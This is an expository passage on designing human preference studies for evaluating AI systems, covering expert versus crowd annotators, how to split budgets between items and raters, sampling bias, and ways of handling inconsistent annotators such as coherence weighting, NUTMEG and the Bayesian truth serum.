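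The teachers in the 2023 study probably noticed real differences that the crowdworkers missed, since GPT-2 was a weak writer. That makes them better at telling good stories from bad ones, but their tastes aren't necessarily typical. They had experience correcting students' essays and may have cared about faults that most readers overlook. The crowdworkers failed when they rated the two kinds of story separately. SPA shows annotators the stories side by side, which should make differences easier to notice.

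*The Next Chapter* (2023) reports large disagreements among Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test, and recommends professional authors or English teachers as more reliable. The workers had received two examples of how to assess a story but no detailed training. Some of the disagreement may have come from these limited instructions, and some from differences in taste that a study of preference ought to record.

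A study can hire more than a few experts. The teachers in the 2023 study received $140 for rating 200 stories, or 70 cents a story. At that rate, reading the 25 stories in an SPA questionnaire would cost $17.50, and the story study's $500 would pay for 28 teachers. If tastes vary as much among teachers as in the first row of the table, the standard error would be at least 0.038, compared with 0.028 for 100 crowdworkers, even if each teacher always gave the same answer to the same question. Hiring five teachers to make 100 judgments each, reading new stories every time, would cost $8,750.

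A crowd with many careless workers can still be more accurate than five experts, as long as the careless answers average 0.50, favoring neither system. If the true average is 0.60 and six in ten crowdworkers type random numbers without reading, the expected average falls to 0.54. With 100 crowdworkers, the typical error from this bias and chance combined is about 0.067, compared with 0.090 for the five experts.

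### When a few people do most of the work

A few annotators can do most of the work even when a dataset has many. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three collections of questions and sentences that crowdworkers had written for training AI models. One of them, OpenBookQA, had 84 writers, but a single person wrote 24% of it and the next four wrote another 29%.

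Geva and colleagues trained a language model on some of the writers and tested it on others. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than when they divided the questions at random. In the other two collections, accuracy dropped in about half of the tests. The researchers then moved some of a productive writer's examples into the training data. In two of the three collections, accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had therefore been relying on the habits of particular writers, and the examples had not been especially hard.

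These annotators were writing rather than judging, so the study doesn't show that a model would learn a few judges' tastes in the same way. But uneven workloads also make estimates of average preference less precise. Differences between people add to the variance of such an estimate by the between-person variance times the sum of the squares of each person's share of the judgments. With the shares in OpenBookQA, that sum is at least 0.081, so 84 people who divided the work this way would give no more precision than about 12 people with equal shares. Limiting SPA annotators to one questionnaire each prevents this problem.

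### Tasks that need only a few judges

All ten people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues described choosing between experts, crowdworkers and AI as a major decision, and Harvey and colleagues call it by far the biggest one in managing annotators. The interviewees saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. Most of the interviewees had worked on law or education, where training can help someone reach a correct answer. Expertise doesn't settle questions of taste in the same way. The five specialists in Chinese painting recruited by Zhao and colleagues had studied the same reference paintings, but all five agreed on fewer than half of the pairs they compared.

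Small groups of annotators are better suited to translation, because people largely agree on what counts as a mistake. In the most detailed method, trained experts mark every error in a translation and classify it by type and severity. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that these experts can cost twice as much as other translators or bilingual speakers, and that the extra work can make each annotated passage up to about ten times as expensive. They tested a simpler method in which annotators mark errors as major or minor, without classifying them by type, and then give a score from 0 to 100.

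The researchers compared 12 translation systems and a human translator, for a total of 78 pairs. Using the simpler method, translators and bilingual speakers put 74 of the pairs in the same order as an earlier expert evaluation. New experts who repeated the full method also matched it on 74 pairs. So the cheaper annotators ranked the systems about as well, though all of them knew both languages and none was an ordinary crowdworker.

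The earlier group of experts was much stricter than the new group, marking an average of 3.37 errors per passage compared with 0.53. Such differences matter little for a ranking if a strict annotator lowers every system's score by the same amount. The variation that matters is in how much annotators prefer one system to another. In SPA, annotators give that preference directly, so their general strictness has no effect, but differences in taste remain.

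Professional translators also disagree more about single documents than about systems as a whole. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from six professionals for English to Chinese and seven for English to German. They compared rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For Chinese, two annotators' rankings based on a single document had an average tau of 0.29, so they ordered roughly 65% of pairs of systems the same way. When the rankings used all the documents both annotators had judged, tau rose to 0.85, or about 92% of pairs. For German it rose from 0.40 to 0.69. We would expect this rise if the annotators had similar standards and single documents were a poor guide to a system.

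### More items or more answers per item

A researcher with a fixed budget has to trade off the number of items against the number of people who judge each one. Riley and colleagues studied this choice by simulating studies with samples of their real ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if every significant difference in one simulated study had the same direction in another. One rating for each of *n* documents produced more stable rankings than two ratings for each of *n*/2 documents.

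A simple calculation explains why. Suppose a system's scores vary from document to document, and each rating adds an independent error. Then

variance with *n* documents rated once = (document variance + rating variance) / *n*

variance with *n*/2 documents rated twice = (2 × document variance + rating variance) / *n*.

Rating *n* documents once and rating half as many twice both use *n* ratings, so they average out rating errors equally well. But halving the number of documents doubles the variance from the choice of documents. With 200 ratings, a document variance of 0.02 and a rating variance of 0.04, the standard error is 0.017 for single ratings and 0.020 for double ratings. In this model, single ratings always give the smaller standard error, and the amount of noise from documents affects only how much smaller it is. Riley and colleagues, by contrast, write that the better choice depends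 on whether documents or annotators add more noise. A second rating is more useful when new documents are hard to find, or when the researcher needs an accurate score for each document.

Riley and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to annotators without expert training. Their simulated studies also reused the same six or seven translators, so the studies can't measure how much the rankings would change with different people. The researchers recommend that one annotator judge all the systems' translations of a document, which made the German rankings about twice as stable as unrestricted assignment did.

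In the story study, each of the 90 annotators received a separate random draw of five prompts, so together they could have seen as many as 450 different prompts. The image study used only 15 descriptions. Recruiting more annotators for it would have given a more precise average for those descriptions, but little more information about others.

Researchers who test whether AI models can predict human judgments often recommend collecting more answers per item, because they want to know how opinion on each one is split. Suppose 60% of people find a comment offensive. With three annotators, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so even a model that predicts 60% will seem wrong. With 100 annotators, the observed share will usually fall between 50% and 70%.

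In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated an ideal model, a slightly worse one and a group of annotators to check whether a statistical test could tell the two models apart. For many common measures, five to ten answers per item were too few. When they measured the average distance between a model's and the annotators' mean answers, 1,000 items required at least 25 answers each. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the annotators, adding items helped more than adding answers per item.

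Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used similar simulations to compare ways of dividing budgets of 100 to 50,000 answers among items. On social media comments labeled for toxicity, a test of whether models matched the majority label worked best with one answer per comment and needed 2,500 answers. A test that compared the full spread of labels needed only 1,000, with 120 answers for each of about eight comments. In each of the five real datasets, 1,000 answers or fewer were enough for at least one measure, and the best designs for comparing the full spread used 40 to 240 answers per item.

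These numbers are hard to apply directly to a study of preferences. In the simulations, each extra human answer came with an extra answer from each model, so some of the benefit may have come from measuring the models better. The best design also depended on the measure of reliability. For comparisons of the full spread of answers, dozens of answers per item worked best for statistical tests, while confidence intervals were narrowest with eight or fewer. The researchers could not afford to collect new data to check their recommendations.

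### Keeping track of who gave each answer

The number of answers per item is different from the number of people in a study. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, illustrate the difference with a restaurant. Either 1,000 people each try one meal, or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. Both plans involve 1,000 tastings. The second reveals more about each meal, but the first includes 980 more people, which is an advantage when estimating how much the public likes the restaurant.

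Both sets of simulations ignored this difference by treating the answers to each item as if they came from new people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this using the DICES safety ratings, in which the same people had judged every conversation. One simulation drew a new group of annotators for each conversation. The other used the same group throughout, so each person's habits carried over from one conversation to the next.

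When the researchers compared the spread of answers by mean absolute error, the best number of annotators per conversation was 40 if each conversation had a new group and 100 if one group judged them all. With a budget of 1,000 answers, the number of conversations therefore fell from 25 to ten. The two-part formula explains the change. New groups of 40 for each of 25 conversations add up to 1,000 people, whose personal habits largely cancel out. If the same 40 people judge every conversation, the between-person variance is divided by only 40, however many conversations they read.

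The figure of 100 is approximate. It was the highest number tested, so the best number could be higher. The researchers also tested only every twentieth number above 20 and estimated each *p* value from 1,000 simulations, so chance may also have affected which number came out best. For matching the majority's answer, the best number stayed at 40. But at a budget of 5,000 answers, the *p* value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 once the simulation kept track of individual annotators, so ignoring their habits had made the evidence look stronger than it was.

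For the toxicity comments, the best number of annotators per comment under mean absolute error rose from 9 to 20. Each comment had only five real annotators, so a simulation with 20 had to reuse the same people. When the researchers cut DICES down to five annotators, its results looked much like those for the toxicity data. The smaller numbers for toxicity may reflect how few people had judged each comment, so they are weak evidence that such a study needs fewer people than one like DICES.

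### Whether a paid crowd represents the population

A large paid crowd may still differ from the people whose preferences a study aims to estimate. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only sampling error, the chance differences between one sample and the next, and not the bias from sampling the wrong people. A study's typical total error is

√(bias² + standard error²).

Suppose a platform's workers like X five points more than the target population does, and both variances are 0.04. The total error is 0.057 with 100 workers and still 0.050 with 10,000. A random sample of 32 people from the target population would be as accurate as the 10,000 workers.

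This is a good argument against buying an ever larger crowd from one source, but it doesn't favor a handful of experts. Five experts drawn without bias would still have an error of 0.090. A crowd of 100 would be less accurate than that only if its bias exceeded about 8.5 points, and real experts probably have some bias too.

The size of the bias depends on who is missing and how much their views differ. If a platform reaches only the kinds of people who make up 60% of the population, and the other 40% like X ten points less, the estimate will be four points too high. The rankings by Petrova and colleagues showed a difference of this kind between younger and older Americans. The story study kept only native English speakers in the United States who already did paid online tasks. Regular online workers may also have more experience with machine-written text than most readers.

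Researchers can deliberately recruit a wider range of annotators. D3code, one of the collections in the simulations, has 4,309 annotators from 21 countries, balanced by age and gender. A large sample also lets researchers look for differences between groups. Suppose 25 of 100 annotators are over 55. The standard error of the gap between them and the others is about 6.5 points, so the gap would have to be at least roughly 13 points to be statistically significant. With 1,000 annotators in the same proportions, about four points would be enough. But researchers can't learn the views of people the platform never reaches, however many annotators they recruit, and balancing age and gender won't help if online workers differ from other people of the same age and gender.

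Researchers can sometimes ask the people who will use a system. *STORIUM* also collected ratings from users of an online storytelling site, who were unpaid and had a stake in the stories. These users would be a poor sample of the general public, but for a company that wants to improve a writing tool for people like them, a few dozen chosen at random could be a better guide than thousands of crowdworkers.

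## Keeping everyone: weights, statistical models and payment for honesty

A researcher who doubts some annotators can still keep them all. The researcher can give inconsistent people less weight in the average, or pay annotators in a way that makes honest answers the most profitable. Most of these methods come from work on questions with correct answers, and some suit questions of taste much less well.

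### Adjusting and weighting inconsistent answers

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, replace people's probabilities with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. When two answers should add up to 1, this means subtracting half the excess over 1 from each, so 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.6 and 0.4.

For a single person's forecasts, this adjustment reduces the total squared error whatever happens. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and the chance of no rain at 0.7, and the adjustment changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. If it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.50 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If it stays dry, it falls from 0.90 to 0.72. In five collections of forecasts, on subjects such as share prices and basketball, Predd and colleagues found that their method had a squared error 3% to 14% lower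 than plain averaging.

The same argument applies to taste if an annotator's true preference probabilities add up to 1. In SPA, this adjustment averages the two directions, which also cancels yea-saying.

Coherence weighting goes further and gives people less influence the more their answers conflict. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measure incoherence by the distance ι (iota) between a person's original and adjusted answers. If two answers add up to 1 + *d*, ι is *d*/√2. One common formula is

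weight = e^(−βι),

where the researcher chooses β (beta). At β = 0 everyone counts equally, and at very high values only the most coherent people count.

Suppose Ana answers 40 for X and 60 for Y, Ben answers 70 and 50, and Cal answers 100 and 60. Divided by 100, their sums are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, and their adjusted answers for X are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. The table compares several ways of combining their answers. The linear rule weights people by how much more coherent they are than the least coherent person, and the rank rule gives Ana, Ben and Cal weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

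| Rule | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Cal's weight | Estimate for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Rank | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Exclude sums above 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The choice of weighting rule decides which system wins. Strong weights also waste data. The effective number of people is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the exponential rule with β = 10, it is about 1.5, although the researcher has paid three people.

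### How much weighting improves forecasts

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tested weights on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. The weighted method was significantly more accurate than the unweighted version. One of the two weights they tested was based on coherence and the other on closeness to the consensus. The second would penalize dissent in a study of taste.

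*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports that adjusting and weighting people's answers gave improvements of up to 30% over a plain average. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the 2013 data, in which 58 students judged claims such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon". They adjusted all the answers first to isolate the effect of weighting. Weighting then reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In data from 2,858 people who calculated probabilities about fictional turtles, it reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Both reductions are the best results from many combinations of formula, β and group size.

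Weighting doesn't always help. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British analysts to estimate the chances that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes. Adjusting each analyst's answers reduced the average error by 35%, and then taking an unweighted average of the adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%. A coherence-weighted average did slightly worse than the unweighted one.

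### Why the gains may not carry over to taste

Collins and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. In the turtle task, people needed the rules of probability to find the answer, so being right required coherence. In the general-knowledge task, coherence helped identify people who knew the facts. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give that claim 100% and its denial 0%, even with dozens of questions in between, while someone who is guessing may forget the first guess and contradict it. Accordingly, weighting by coherence helped more when related questions were far apart.

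Neither explanation applies to a question like "which writer do you prefer?" Ana may be more coherent than Cal because she has a better memory for numbers or knows to subtract from 100, but neither would make her taste more typical of the population. Weighting by coherence would also give extra influence to people with strong preferences, because they tend to be more coherent.

The complementarity check is a poor basis for weights even on factual questions. According to Collins and colleagues, Karvetski's team got better results when they left complementarity out of the weights, because people who didn't know an answer often gave 50 to both a claim and its denial, and so passed the check. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50 to everything. Under the strongest weights, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 in one condition, because a larger group was more likely to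 include one of these four. In the general-knowledge data, a person's coherence on other questions only weakly predicted their accuracy on the current one, which counts against rules that discard all of someone's answers because of one bad pair.

Suppose, though, that incoherence did reveal how noisy each annotator's answers were. The most precise average would then weight each person by

1 / (between-person variance + that person's within-person variance).

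In the earlier examples, the variance between people was 0.04. If half the annotators have a within-person variance of 0.01 and the other half 0.04, each careful annotator should get a weight of 1/(0.04 + 0.01) = 20 and each noisy one 1/(0.04 + 0.04) = 12.5, a ratio of only 1.6. These weights would reduce the standard error by less than 3% compared with equal weights. If everyone were estimating the same fact, the between-person variance would be zero, the ratio would be 4, and the standard error would fall by 20%. With β = 10, the exponential formula gives Ana about 70 times Cal's weight, which is far too much for a question on which sincere people differ.

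### Models that allow groups to disagree

A statistical model can estimate people's reliability from the whole pattern of answers. For *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 people give probabilities for 1,200 general-knowledge claims. A typical person was on the right side of 50% for about 62% of the claims, and averaging 100 people's ratings raised this to about 75%. The researchers built a model that estimates each person's accuracy and overconfidence together with the probability of each claim. Without an answer key, it performed about as well as a method that used known answers to correct each person's ratings.

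The model can do this because each claim is either true for everyone or false for everyone. On a question of taste, it would treat a dissenting annotator as inaccurate. MACE has the same problem because it assumes one true answer per item. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes this assumption by letting each group of annotators have its own true answer. The researcher has to specify each person's group, for example by age or gender. Otherwise NUTMEG works like MACE, and Ivey and colleagues call answers given from habit "spam".

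Suppose two older annotators call a comment inoffensive while eight younger ones call it offensive. If each older annotator spams 20% of the time, choosing between the two labels at random when they do, each gives the older group's true answer with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the model has no other information about the item, two matching labels make "inoffensive" 81 times as likely as "offensive" to be the older group's answer (0.9²/0.1²). With one label the ratio is 9, and if the two labels disagree, they favor neither answer.

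Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the average rate of spam rose from 0 to 25%, its accuracy in recovering the minority's answers fell by an average of 4.22%. The other methods became less accurate for the minority as the groups differed on a larger share of items. NUTMEG's estimates of individual reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

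Estimating a small group's answers takes many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to estimate its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels were not enough to match that. One reason is that many items get no minority labels. With random assignment, this happens to about 17% of items with five labels and a 30% minority (0.7⁵), and 21% with 15 labels and a 10% minority (0.9¹⁵). The model then has to estimate the minority's answer from similar items.

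The simulations suit NUTMEG because all sincere members of a group agree on every item, as the model assumes. Members of real groups often disagree. Suppose 60% of older readers prefer story X and 40% prefer Y, and they split 60/40 on every other pair too, with different people in the minority each time. NUTMEG would report that older readers prefer X. A typical sincere reader would match the group's answer 60% of the time, the same rate as someone who picks at random on 80% of items and gives the group's answer on the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). So the model still treats dissent within a group as spam. It also reports only the majority's answer, while a study of preference needs to know that the majority was 60%.

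Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real data contain other kinds of disagreement. They also trained language models on real ratings, using groups defined by age, gender, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the distribution of each group's ratings better than models trained on labels from other methods. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant, perhaps because the groups did not systematically disagree. Demographics may often be too crude for this purpose, since they explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings.

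### The Bayesian truth serum

Payment can discourage careless answers before anyone gives them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of people will choose each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe it, the score for an answer is

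log (actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. If 40% of annotators choose story X and the geometric mean of all annotators' predictions of that share is 30%, everyone who chose X scores log(0.40/0.30), or 0.29 using natural logarithms. A minority answer can therefore score higher than the majority answer.

Honest answers score higher because people's own tastes are evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 70% or 30% of people prefer X. A reader who prefers X now thinks there is a 70% chance that the 70% figure is right, and so predicts that 58% of people will choose X (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). A reader who prefers Y predicts 42%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

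| Share who prefer X | Score for answering X | Score for answering Y |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.285 | −0.433 |
| 30% | −0.433 | 0.285 |

A reader who prefers X expects 0.7 × 0.285 − 0.3 × 0.433 = 0.07 points from answering honestly and −0.22 from answering Y. Someone who hasn't read the stories expects −0.07 from either answer, so reading is worth about 0.14 points. If reading takes an extra 15 minutes and the annotator values that time at $8 an hour, each point must be worth about $14 to justify the effort. An honest reader would then earn either $4 more or $6 less than the base payment, depending on what other people prefer.

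For this reason a low score is not evidence of dishonesty, as Weaver and Prelec point out, and researchers shouldn't use it to exclude people. The incentive also disappears when people already know how opinion is divided. If everyone correctly predicts 60% for X and 40% for Y, both answers score 0, so people earn nothing extra for reading the question.

BTS also requires that people start with the same beliefs, update them correctly and expect others to be honest, and that the sample be large. *Collective Revelation* illustrates the first assumption with the question "Do you prefer red or white wine?" It is as if a coin toss decided each person's preference, and everyone had the same beliefs about how the coin might be weighted. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people satisfy such assumptions exactly, since those who share an opinion often make different predictions. But there is good evidence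 that people treat their own views as a guide to others'. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to wear a "Repent" sign around campus gave higher estimates of how many other students would be willing than those who were unwilling did.

### Peer prediction and the uninformative answer

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a related method called peer prediction. The researcher turns each annotator's answer into a forecast of what another person will say, and pays the annotator according to the forecast's accuracy. Annotators don't have to make forecasts themselves, but the researcher must know their starting beliefs to calculate the forecasts.

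With the beliefs in the example above, the answer X is treated as a forecast that another annotator has a 58% chance of choosing X, and the answer Y as a forecast that this chance is 42%. The researcher could pay according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other annotator's actual answer, plus a fixed base payment to keep the total positive. If everyone else is honest, someone who prefers X expects 0.58 × log 0.58 + 0.42 × log 0.42 = −0.68 from answering X and −0.73 from answering Y, before the base payment.

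But if everyone answers X without reading the stories, each person gets log 0.58, or −0.54, which is more than they would get for answering honestly. Nobody would gain by being the only one to switch to Y, since that would pay log 0.42, or −0.87. Annotators can therefore earn more for less work by all giving an answer that reveals nothing about the stories. They can do this without communicating if one answer stands out, such as the first on the list.

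BTS makes this kind of coordination less attractive. If everyone answers X and predicts that everyone else will too, each person scores log(1/1) = 0, slightly less than the 0.07 that someone who reads and answers honestly expects. But the difference may be too small to make reading worth the effort, and Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that honesty is not the only stable outcome under BTS.

### Tests of the truth serum

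To measure honesty, Weaver and Prelec gave people a list of names and terms, a third of them made up, and asked which ones they recognized. In their first experiment, 133 people answered questions about 72 items. Some learned that the third of participants with the highest BTS scores would receive $25 each, while in the control group a random third received $25. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

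People in the BTS group claimed to recognize fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when they could earn money by exaggerating. They also took longer, averaging 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds. The researchers had told them that the scoring rewarded honesty and that its inventor had published it in *Science*, so the description may have had more effect than the formula. But in another experiment, people who received BTS payments without an explanation claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. BTS also worked better than asking people to sign an oath to tell the truth.

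Recognition is private, but it differs from taste, since a claim to know an invented item is always false. The test closest to a preference study concerned contributions to a public good. Surveys of what people would pay for public goods are prone to bias, and Weaver and Prelec report that BTS eliminated it. An SPA study could use BTS by asking people which system they prefer instead of how likely they are to prefer it, but it would lose the information about how sure they are.

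### One slider for both directions

A researcher can also design the question to prevent inconsistent answers. In the turtle experiments, participants set probabilities with a slider. If they gave one species 20%, the other automatically got 80%.

With such a slider in SPA, an annotator who chooses *x* for X automatically gives 100 − *x* for Y. Everyone would pass the complementarity check, including people who drag the slider to a random place, so researchers would learn nothing about the annotators from it. Collins and colleagues warn researchers who plan to use coherence as a signal not to make it this easy to achieve.

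A slider still prevents arithmetic errors and requires half as many answers. People may tend to drag it to the right, but the researcher can put X on the right for half the annotators and on the left for the others. If the habit adds five points to whichever system is on the right, the effects then cancel in the average. Showing the same person the slider again with the ends reversed would restore the complementarity check, but would require another question.

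### Asking annotators to reconsider

The researcher can also point out the conflict and let the annotator resolve it, since only the annotator knows what they meant. Suppose someone answers 80 for X and 70 for Y, when the two should sum to 100. The mathematical adjustment gives 55 and 45, but the annotator may have misread the second question and meant 80 and 20, or misread the first and meant 30 and 70.

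Reconsidering shares a weakness with the slider, since a careless annotator can change the 70 to 20 without rereading anything, so the researcher should also keep and analyze the original answers. A message that says "your answer for Y should be 20" would favor the first answer, which the researcher could avoid by showing both answers and asking the annotator to check them. If only those who fail get a second chance, they will have thought about the question more than the others, so letting everyone review their answers would be fairer. There seems to be no direct test of whether this improves estimates of preference, but a researcher could run one by offering the review to a random half of the annotators.

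### Reporting several cut-offs

Researchers who do exclude people can show how much the result depends on the exclusion rule. Collins and colleagues did something similar for weights, comparing three formulas, three values of β and groups of up to 100 people. A study of preference could report its results at several cut-offs, as in this invented example with 100 annotators.

| Sums allowed | People kept | Average for X |
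|---|---|---|
| Any | 100 | 62.0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 93 | 62.8 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 71 | 64.0 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 48 | 66.0 |

X is ahead under every rule, but the size of its lead is less certain. Judging from the table, the first seven people excluded must have averaged about 51, close to what random typing would produce. The next 45 averaged about 59, and excluding them causes 3.2 points of the estimate's four-point rise. Their sums missed 1 by only 0.1 to 0.5, so many could be sincere people with mild preferences.

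The researcher should choose the cut-offs before seeing the answers. Trying four and reporting only the most favorable result raises the chance of a false positive. If the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In practice it is lower because the samples overlap, but still above 5%. Even a result that holds at every cut-off can be biased, because none of these rules excludes people who always type 50.
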